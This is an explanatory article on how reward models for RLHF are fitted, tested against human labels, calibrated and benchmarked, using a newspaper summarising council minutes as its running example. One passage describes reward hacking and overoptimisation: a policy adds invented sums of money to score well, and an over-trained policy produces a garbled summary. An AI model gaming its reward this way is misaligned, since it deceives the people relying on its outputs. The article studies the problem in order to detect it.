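# Checking and correcting learned models of human values over time

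## What a reward model is and why its accuracy can change

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a candidate output and returns a single number estimating how good people would find that output. AI developers fit reward models to human judgements, then use the scores to train other models, chiefly the language models behind chat assistants. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a fair summary, but most people can say which of two answers is better. RLHF was central to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following written instructions, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) still treat the same sequence of steps as standard in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

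Reward models are a type of value model, a learned stand-in for human values that developers use to score outputs. The important property of a value model is its fidelity, which is how closely its rankings of the outputs it currently has to score agree with the values it stands in for. Because outputs change during training and people's values can change too, fidelity can fall even if the model's parameters stay the same. Any change in fidelity over time is called drift.

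### From comparisons to a trained policy

Suppose a regional newspaper wants a language model to summarise the minutes of town council meetings, and needs a reward model to tell good summaries from bad ones. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a reward model in this way at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, and later developers have largely kept their method.

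They started with a model that already imitated human-written summaries and gathered several candidate summaries of each post. Paid labellers saw two summaries at a time and picked the better one, producing 64,832 comparisons. Lambert warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, that the chosen answer is often only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

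Then comes the fitting. The developers take a language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, the score $r$. They also need a rule that connects scores to picks. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r(B) - r(A))}$$

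Suppose the newspaper's reward model gives summary A a score of 2 and summary B a score of 1. Then $\exp(1 - 2)$ is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is 1/1.37, or 73%. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 88% if A's score is 2 higher, and 95% if it is 3 higher.

Fitting a reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the model. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, and it adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. A confident wrong ranking produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

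The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its result. A score of 5 therefore has no meaning by itself. Stiennon's team dealt with this by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Reward models from different years can have very different raw scores and still rank every pair of outputs the same way.

The formula also assigns each output a single score for everybody, which causes more trouble. A prediction that labellers will choose A 73% of the time comes from the same scores whether all of them waver between A and B, or 73% firmly choose A and the other 27% just as firmly choose B.

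In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, writes a summary. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes higher-scoring summaries more likely. Over many rounds, the policy's average score rises. That score is the proxy reward, the quantity that training actually maximises. The method worked well in the Reddit project. Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation.

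### Keeping the policy close, and choosing without training

Stiennon and colleagues did not let the policy climb without limit. They subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the policy moved away from the model it started as. The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence. For each output one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new policy and its probability under the starting model, and then averages over the outputs that the new policy produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero. If the starting model wrote either of two summaries with equal chance, and the trained policy writes the first one nine times in ten, the divergence is

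$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats.}$$

The number grows large when the policy often writes things that the starting model would hardly ever have written.

In the Reddit project, the KL penalty discouraged the policy from settling on one kind of summary for everything and kept it near the sort of text on which the reward model had been somewhat useful. Most RLHF systems still had such a penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. But KL divergence measures only how far a policy has moved, not whether it has improved, since a large change can make it better and a small one can make it worse.

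Developers can also use a value model without changing the language model. In best-of-n, the newspaper would draw, say, 16 summaries of the same meeting from its language model, score them all and print the one with the highest score. The printed summaries would still differ, as a group, from what the language model ordinarily writes, so Lambert considers it meaningful to measure their KL divergence from the starting model. Picking the top score selects for the value model's mistakes along with its good judgements, so if one of the 16 summaries has a high score it does not deserve, the newspaper will probably print that one.

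### AI judges and rubrics

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers give the scoring to an AI judge, a language model with a prompt that tells it how to grade. The prompt may ask only which of two answers is better, or it may include a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and orders them by how finely they divide the judgement. The judge gives one overall verdict in the coarsest methods, scores qualities such as accuracy and coverage separately in finer ones, and answers a series of yes-or-no questions in the finest.

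*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how yes-or-no answers become a training signal. Each prompt has its own criteria, with positive weights for things a response should have and negative weights for things it should not. The judge decides whether each criterion holds, and the program combines the answers into one score. For the council minutes, a rubric might give 3 points for naming every decision and 2 for stating what each will cost, and subtract 4 for any claim the minutes do not support. A summary that does all three scores 1 point.

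Anyone can read a rubric. An editor who disagrees with its weight on costs can change it in a minute, whereas the weight a fitted reward model gives to costs is somewhere among billions of parameters. How the judge applies the rubric is harder to inspect, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the choice of judge changes the trained policy even when the rubric stays the same. The rubric and the judge together make up the value model, so a newspaper that replaces its judge with a newer release has a new value model even if the rubric hasn't changed.

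### What counts as the target

The target of a value model is what the model is meant to approximate. The term can refer to at least three things: the labels people gave, the judgement they would give consistently, and the judgement they would endorse on reflection with full information.

Developers' labels record what somebody clicked, under particular instructions and often in a hurry. A labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes. Stiennon's team knew of the problem from an earlier OpenAI project, in which labellers approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a genuine preference tends to hold when a person is asked the same question later or in different words, and that many labels would fail this test.

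Reflective judgement requires more than consistency, since a perfectly consistent person can still be misinformed. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) separates the preferences a person's behaviour reveals from those she would have if she were rational and informed. It notes that aiming at the second kind requires researchers to correct the preferences they observe, which means deciding what the correction should be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values and should not themselves be the target.

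These can differ even for a single pair of summaries. Late on a Friday, a labeller at the newspaper picks summary A because it came first on the screen. On three other days, with the order shuffled, she picks B because it reads better. Then she goes through the minutes herself, finds that B reports a budget as passed when the council had postponed it, and settles on A. Her Friday label matches her considered view only by coincidence, because she based it on the order of the summaries.

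The most common test of a reward model uses held-out labels. Developers set aside some of the comparisons before fitting the model, then count how often it gives the higher score to the output that the labeller picked. This measures agreement with the labels, and it measures agreement with consistent or reflective judgement only as far as the labels track it. If most labellers overrate confident prose, the held-out labels contain the same bias, and a reward model that has learned it will do better on the test than one that has not. The labels are a measurable substitute for considered judgement, which is the actual target and which no dataset contains directly. OpenAI acknowledged a related limit in its plain-language account *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, writing that the method can train a model towards good behaviour once somebody has defined it but cannot supply the definition.

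### How fidelity is lost

A fault or change in the value model, the outputs it has to score, or the target can lower fidelity. The newspaper could face all three problems.

Its reward model may be inaccurate from the start. In the pairs of summaries that labellers compared, the longer one was usually more complete, so the model learned to score length and now ranks a padded summary above a concise one that covers the same decisions. Stiennon's team found a similar tendency in their own work. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

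Fitting the labels is also hard in general. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) fitted ten language models to a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. None of them reached 0.74 from the text alone on ROC-AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When the researchers added four simple measurements of each response, including its length and toxicity, the best score rose to 0.84. The text-only models had evidently missed something in the labels. The better models may not have come closer to the target, though, because a model can predict labels more accurately by counting words.

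The second problem arises during training. Suppose that labellers saw exact sums of money only in the more careful summaries, and that the reward model scores such sums highly. The policy learns to include them, and soon it adds sums that do not appear in the minutes. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score through features that do not make the output better. Labellers never compared summaries like this, so the reward model had no training data that would teach it to score them lower. In an extreme example that OpenAI published, a policy trained too hard against the reward model summarised a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man who asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Researchers call this overoptimisation, which means training past the point where a higher score still brings better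 outputs. It is also one reason why developers try to collect comparisons on the current model's own outputs, since, as Lambert explains, different models write in different ways.

The third problem is that readers' preferences can change, even if the model has no fault and the summaries stay the same. Two years on, after a scandal over councillors' business interests, readers who once wanted only the decisions also want to know who voted for each one, but the reward model still ranks summaries by the old preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system aligned to a snapshot of people's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. It adds that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems. Readers who have seen only machine-written summaries for two years may have come to like whatever the machine writes, in which case the reward model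 seems successful partly because it helped shape their preferences.

The three problems can look alike to the editor, since in each case readers complain about summaries that score well. The original held-out test helps only with the first, and only where labellers did pick the shorter summary. Say the reward model agreed with 70% of the held-out labels in its first month. If the newspaper reruns that test after the policy has begun inventing sums, or after readers have changed their minds, the result will still be 70%, because the model, the test summaries and their labels have not changed. Somebody has to label the new summaries to catch the invented sums, and relabel the old ones to catch the change in taste.

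## How reliable human judgements are as a reference

The newspaper uses its new labels as the reference for checking the reward model, but these labels will contain errors of their own. If the model matched 70% of the labels last year and matches 65% this year, the editor can't tell whether the model got worse or the labellers got sloppier unless she knows how often the labels are wrong.

### Agreement and consistency

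The simplest way to estimate that error is to give two people the same pairs of summaries and count how often they make the same choice. In the Reddit project, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time when they evaluated the finished summaries. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

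$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

For 73% agreement on two-way choices, kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.46. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The rate of agreement alone doesn't show why people disagree. They may have different tastes, the pair they are comparing may be hard to judge, or someone may not have read it. Other checks help separate these causes.

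| Check | What it needs | What a poor result can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Several people label the same items | Different tastes, hard items, unclear instructions or careless work |
| Repetition | One person labels an item again after enough time to forget it | No stable view, careless work or a change of mind |
| Rewording | Two versions of an item that mean the same thing | Judgements that depend on phrasing |
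| Reordering | The same two outputs in swapped positions | A habit of choosing by position |
| Related items | Several items that bear on the same value | No settled position on that value |

A labeller can pass the last four checks and still misunderstand what they are being asked to judge. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect this. They suggest interviewing labellers about how they read the criteria, and testing statistically whether groups respond differently to the same item.

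Language researchers rarely ask people to label the same thing twice. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 relevant ones that reported doing so. In their own experiment, 16 people labelled 200 short texts on four tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive, and labelled them again two weeks later. They repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched one another 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier labellers disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones. Even so, much of the apparent disagreement between people could come from individuals labelling inconsistently.

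Abercrombie's team proposed reading the two rates together. If people disagree with one another but repeat their own answers, they probably hold different views. If they also change their own answers, the item is probably ambiguous or the work careless. This is plausible, but the team's experiment did not confirm it. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and these categories were not significantly related to either rate.

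Some judgements do fit the pattern of stable differences between people. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. They agreed only modestly on overall similarity (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.37). But when people rated the same pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the first, though that is a generous margin on a five-point scale.

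How strongly somebody prefers an answer may also affect whether they repeat the choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where only one answer drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 comparisons again and made the same choice in 51 (68.0%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (73.9%) where they had first called an answer much better, and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. The questions were their own, so they were not guessing what somebody else wanted. With so few comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance, though it is in the expected direction.

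The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the strong preferences. This makes the reference steadier, but it also makes the test easier than actual use, where the model has to rank close pairs too.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Survey research offers one explanation for these reversals. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave answers that looked random. They apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, and later researchers suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri's team applied the idea to RLHF and divided labels into four types:

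- A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team would exclude such labels or give them less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever she happens to notice. Somebody rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive. Here the team recommends a better question and cautious interpretation.
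- A measurement artefact comes from the labelling procedure, for instance when somebody misunderstands the task or does not read the response. One person rated a reply that merely repeated the user's words 47 once and 1 another time. The remedy is to fix the procedure or screen the labellers.
- A genuine preference tends to survive repetition and rewording, to predict what the person actually chooses, and to fit with her related views. It can still waver a little. The team's example is a person who rated a chatbot's agreement with a political statement 63 and 85. These labels are suitable for training.

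The examples come from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PRISM-X*. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded scores from 1 to 100 without showing them. Ghafouri's team also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The dataset's own paper, *PluriHarms* (2026), cautions that all the annotators were in the United States and rated prompts in English without seeing any responses.

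The team looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated and counted ratings at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Both counts probably include some reasonable judgements. In about half of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two responses differed, so one may have deserved a higher score. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in substance, for example in how graphic they were.

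Stronger evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases where somebody gave the identical response from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart. The team classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions depend on how the researchers read each case. They used "non-attitude" largely where they could think of no plausible preference, so, unsurprisingly, all 18 greetings and similar exchanges fell into that group. Because they studied only inconsistent cases, the 44 don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

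The effect of wording is easier to see. Three of the PluriHarms pairs made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Ghafouri's team then examined how harm judgements change when researchers leave out the least consistent annotators. They report that this flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Dropping the less consistent half of the annotators would move the overall mean rating by about 6.6 points out of 100, not the 13.2 they report. According to the paper's appendix, 13.2 points is the gap between the less consistent half and the more consistent half, who rated prompts as more harmful.

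The appendix also breaks down the flipped verdicts. The team simulated panels of five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels drawn from the consistent half reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everybody on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the inconsistent half did so on 11. The choice of panel affects the verdict, but a reversal alone doesn't show which verdict is better.

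The measure of consistency in this analysis is also open to question, because it does not use repeated items. It divides the variation in a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variation in random sets of her ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy requests from serious ones will give widely varying ratings within the theme and may look inconsistent. The filter may therefore remove some of the more discerning judges. Ghafouri's team leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

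One objection to the whole approach is that variable answers can still express a weak preference. If somebody picks summary A on three days out of four, she leans towards A, and a model can learn that from her labels. The Bradley-Terry model already turns such proportions into small differences in score. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but reply that the same statistics can arise when a person has no preference. They can also arise when her answers follow the wording or order of the options, an effect the reward model should not learn.

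The second part of the reply is stronger. If labellers without a preference choose at random, their labels push the two scores together, which is about right for a pair that nobody cares about. The developers wasted money on those labels but did not teach the model a false value. A habit of choosing the first option does more damage if the better-written summaries tend to come first, and collecting more labels in the same way will not remove that bias.

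A stable average of human judgements can still be biased. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and compared the preferences estimated from each. The reliability was about 0.97, which shows that averaging over many people can remove much of the random variation. But a bias that most of the labellers share would appear in both halves, so this comparison would not reveal it.

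### The ceiling on a model's score

Errors in the labels limit the score that even a perfect model can reach, but that limit can be higher than the rate at which labellers agree with each other. When two labellers disagree about which of two options is better, only one of them is wrong, so each can be right more often than the two agree. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses the agreement rate as a practical upper bound for its model. Any two experts comparing AI-written research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, and the model scored 65.7%.

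Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each labeller finds it with probability $a$, independently of the other. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 73% of the time, then

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73, \qquad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.73 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.84.$$

Each labeller is right about 84% of the time. A perfect model tested against single labels would therefore score only about 84%, because it would disagree with the labels that are wrong.

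An imperfect model that is right with probability $q$ matches a label when both are right or both are wrong. The newspaper's reward model matched 70% of the held-out labels, so

$$0.84q + 0.16(1-q) = 0.70, \qquad q \approx 0.79.$$

If the newspaper's labellers agree with each other 73% of the time, the model that seemed wrong on 30% of pairs is wrong on about 21%.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports real figures close to these. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. Reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of labellers left out of training. The calculation converts these two match rates into accuracies of about 83% and 79%. A second group of labellers, hired without a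 screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, which would put the ceiling at 87%. A ceiling therefore applies only to a particular group of labellers and the items they judged.

The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, including the assumption that labellers are equally accurate on every pair. Stiennon's team found that researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. In an extreme case, labellers would always be right on 46% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 54%. They would still agree 73% of the time, on all of the easy pairs and half of the rest. But each would be right only 73% of the time, and a perfect model would match only 73% of the labels, so the labellers' agreement rate would be the ceiling. For most datasets with 73% agreement, the ceiling should fall between 73% and 84%, as long as labellers do at least as well as a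 coin toss on every pair.

Majority votes can help show where a dataset falls in that range. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If everybody made independent mistakes at the same rate, it should have risen to about 78%. If the disagreements came from random guesses on hard pairs, it should not have risen at all, because the majority of three random guesses is still random. The Reddit labels therefore seem closer to the upper end.

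The labellers' errors must also be independent of each other. If most of them overrate confident prose, they will often agree on the wrong summary, and 84% will be too high an estimate of how often they are right. The model's errors must also be independent of the labellers'. If the model has learned from them to overrate confident prose, the estimate of 79% will be too high as well, because measuring agreement can't reveal errors that the labellers and the model all share.

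*TripScore* (2025), which evaluates AI travel plans, applied the same formula to judgements with three possible answers and tried to check the assumptions. From the agreement between pairs of annotators, the formula predicts that all three annotators will agree on about 59% of items, and they agreed on 59.0%. This match supports the assumptions less than it seems to, because with two possible answers the pairwise rate alone determines how often all three people agree, whatever the cause of their errors. With three possible answers, the only other factor is how often all three choose differently.

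Developers can also overrate a model by comparing its answers with a majority vote while comparing each person's answers with another person's. Under the assumptions above, the majority of three labellers is right 93% of the time, and the newspaper's model would match it on about 75% of pairs. Two labellers agree on 73%, so the model would seem to outperform them even though it is right less often than any one of them. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) warns against this kind of comparison and proposes measuring how many independent human raters are needed to match the model's performance.

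### Choices in building a reference

The newspaper first has to choose its labellers. Researchers can't easily pass their own judgements on to hired workers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its authors picked the same one of four options about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They sent a labelling company instructions and about 100 worked examples, but its labellers matched the authors only 38% of the time on the sentiment task and 46% on summaries. For the council minutes, readers can say which summary is clearer, but few of them will know whether it is correct, so the newspaper could ask readers about clarity and a reporter who attended the meeting about correctness. At least some of the labellers should also be new to the project, since a model can learn the quirks of the people who trained it.

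The right number of labels per item depends on what the editor wants to know. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations based on datasets of toxicity and other subjective judgements to study how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more people per item. Korn and Welty (2026) explain the results in *Building better AI benchmarks*. Extra items usually help more when developers are checking a model against the majority view, but measuring the range of opinion requires more people per item, often over ten. With a suitable balance, about 1,000 labels in total can be enough. To calculate a ceiling, the editor needs at least two labels on some of the pairs.

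Discussion can also improve labels. The researchers in the Reddit project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that agreement may have been deference to a confident colleague, so it is safer to collect independent labels first and then discuss them.

Labellers should usually be able to say that they have no preference. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68. If the researchers had forced a choice, many of those ties would have been recorded as preferences. Labellers also need a separate "cannot judge" option. Otherwise, pairs they can't judge may be recorded as ties and wrongly treated as evidence that the two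 answers deserve similar scores.

Finally, the newspaper has to decide which items to repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a random 5–8% of each person's items, drawn from every type of content, after at least 20 other items and preferably in a different session. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. If the newspaper repeated only contentious summaries, as Abercrombie's team did with contentious texts, it would underestimate how reliable its labels were. It should also swap the order of the two summaries in half of the repeats. If it swapped them all, it couldn't tell whether someone had changed their mind or tended to choose whichever summary came first.

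Fifteen to 20 repeats per person seem too few to estimate that person's consistency, though Ghafouri's team considers them enough. Someone who repeats her choice 74% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 90% on 20 repeats, and someone choosing at random could reach 70%. The newspaper would do better to pool everyone's repeats to estimate the error of the whole reference, and to gather more repeats from any one labeller before dropping them. It should also keep the repeated pairs, because a later change in readers' judgements will be visible only if it is larger than this ordinary inconsistency.

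## Testing a reward model against human choices before it is used

The newspaper can test its reward model on held-out comparisons in a few minutes. Training a policy on the model's scores and asking readers about the results takes far longer, so developers use the quick test to predict the result of the slow one. The quick test is fairly good at predicting which reward model will pick good outputs from a batch, but much worse at predicting which one will train a good policy.

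### Accuracy and calibration

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranks as the labeller did. Guessing gives 50%. The newspaper's model reached 70%. Errors in the labels would limit even a perfect model to about 84%. The margin of error on the 70% is about 4 points either way with 500 pairs and 2 points with 2,000. The test pairs should come from meetings that are absent from the training data. Otherwise the model may do well because it has learned what people liked about those particular meetings.

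A best-of-4 test gives the reward model one right output and three wrong ones, and the model passes an item only if it scores the right one highest. Random guessing would pass 25% of items. The test is much harder than ranking pairs. If a model had a 90% chance of ranking the right output above each wrong one, and these chances were independent, it would pass only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the items.

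Both measures ignore how far apart the scores are. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each gap between scores into a probability, and a reward model is well calibrated if those probabilities match what labellers do. Among all the pairs where it predicts a 73% chance that the labeller will pick the higher-scoring output, labellers should pick that output 73% of the time. Suppose the newspaper sorts 1,000 held-out pairs by the gap in score:

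| Gap in score | Pairs | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 73% | 58% |
| 2 | 300 | 88% | 72% |
| 3 | 300 | 95% | 84% |

The model gets 700 pairs right, and it is right most often where the gap is largest, as it should be. But it is overconfident in every row. The expected calibration error averages the mismatch over the groups, weighting each by its size:

$$0.4 \times |0.58 - 0.73| + 0.3 \times |0.72 - 0.88| + 0.3 \times |0.84 - 0.95| \approx 0.14$$

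The predictions are off by 14 points on average. Dividing every score by two would lower the predictions to 62%, 73% and 82% and cut the error to about 3 points, without changing how any pair is ranked.

Accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 26.7 points for a model with 69.6% accuracy and 5.2 points for one with 90.9%. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found a strong but imperfect link between accuracy and calibration across many public reward models. The link was weakest for mathematics and for exact instructions, perhaps because a small error in these tasks makes the whole answer wrong.

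Whether calibration matters depends on how the reward model is used. In best-of-n, halving every score changes nothing, because the same summary still scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty is subtracted from the score, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty, unless the training program rescales the scores. An overconfident model can therefore make the policy change more than the developers intended. *SWE-RM* (2025), which concerns reward models for programming agents, also shows mathematically that training updates become biased when the program treats a miscalibrated score as a probability of success. Developers can correct an overall scale error by adjusting the penalty, but this doesn't correct errors that differ from one kind of output to another.

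### RewardBench 2

Developers who don't want to build their own test can use a public one. *RewardBench* (2024), the first public benchmark for reward models, consisted of pairs of answers, many to prompts from existing evaluations. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues published its successor, *RewardBench 2*, in 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. The team also checked the prompts against 20 common evaluations of language models to make sure that none overlapped.

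The benchmark has six domains. Factuality, mathematics and safety test whether the reward model favours accurate answers, correct solutions and proper refusals. Precise instruction following uses constraints that a program can check, such as answering without the letter u. Focus tests whether the model marks down answers that stray from the question. These five use the best-of-4 format. The sixth, ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between two right answers, such as "red" and "green".

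Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The best model Malik and colleagues list averaged 77.2%, and none of the leading models passed more than 55.3% of the precise-instruction items. Some of the drop comes from the format. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split the items into pairs and left out ties, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1%. A preview version of it had scored 67.7% in the original format.

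People wrote most of the prompts but did not choose most of the winning answers. Two AI judges had to agree on which answers were factual, a program checked the constraints, and an AI judge used rubrics to assign the safety labels. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a reward model recognises correct answers. The newspaper would learn little from it about which of two accurate summaries readers find clearer.

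Malik's team then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use. For best-of-n sampling, they drew 16 answers to each prompt from one language model, had each of 113 reward models score them, and graded the top-scoring answers on seven evaluations, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The average grade had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so a developer choosing among the top ten can expect less guidance from the score.

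### Why training results are harder to predict

For reinforcement learning, Malik's team used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual algorithm for RLHF. The benchmark identified the weakest reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good policies. The team reported the best checkpoint from each run, which may hide some differences, since a policy that improved and then deteriorated is scored at its peak.

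Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than this middle group and often failed to improve the policy at all. The team had built them on Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1, while the policy came from the Tulu version. Both versions come from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so sharing a base was not enough, and the later training had to match too. Results also fell when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts. The experiments don't show why, but a reward model may be most accurate on the kind of text written by the model it was built from. The team advises copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from one's own policy, rather than downloading the finished model.

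Other experiments also found that a reward model's accuracy was less closely linked to policy results with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward, the score that an experiment treats as the truth, and used the others to train policies. They measured how much of the possible gain in gold reward each policy achieved. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Calibration error was only weakly correlated with the results, at 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

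One reason is that reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, changes the policy's outputs, and the test cannot cover outputs that do not exist yet.

The spread of the scores also matters, because a policy learns from differences between the scores of its own outputs. A reward model that scores three summaries 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may have ranked them perfectly, but the policy can learn little from such small differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when scores vary too little across the starting policy's outputs, so a more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one. The best reward model may also differ between policies, because some policies write more varied outputs than others. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a likely example. A judge with 8 billion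 parameters did well on a fixed test but gave nearly identical scores within each group of four answers, and a judge with 1.7 billion parameters trained a better policy. However, the researchers inspected only eight groups per judge.

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm. Suppose the newspaper's policy often writes a dull but correct summary and very rarely an excellent one. Training first makes the dull summary more likely, because it comes up often and scores above average, and the policy can get stuck writing it. A reward model that wrongly gave dull summaries a very low score would be less accurate but might lead the policy to write excellent ones sooner. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen for a simplified kind of policy.

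They used the idea to adjust the accuracy measure. A wrong ranking no longer counts as an error if the rejected output scores below the policy's own average, since training will not normally make such an output more common. They tested the adjusted measure with 13 reward models and four small policies. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but no version had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models capture individual tastes, found similarly weak correlations for its own scores, 0.26 with best-of-n and 0.37 with PPO.

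### An experiment judged by people

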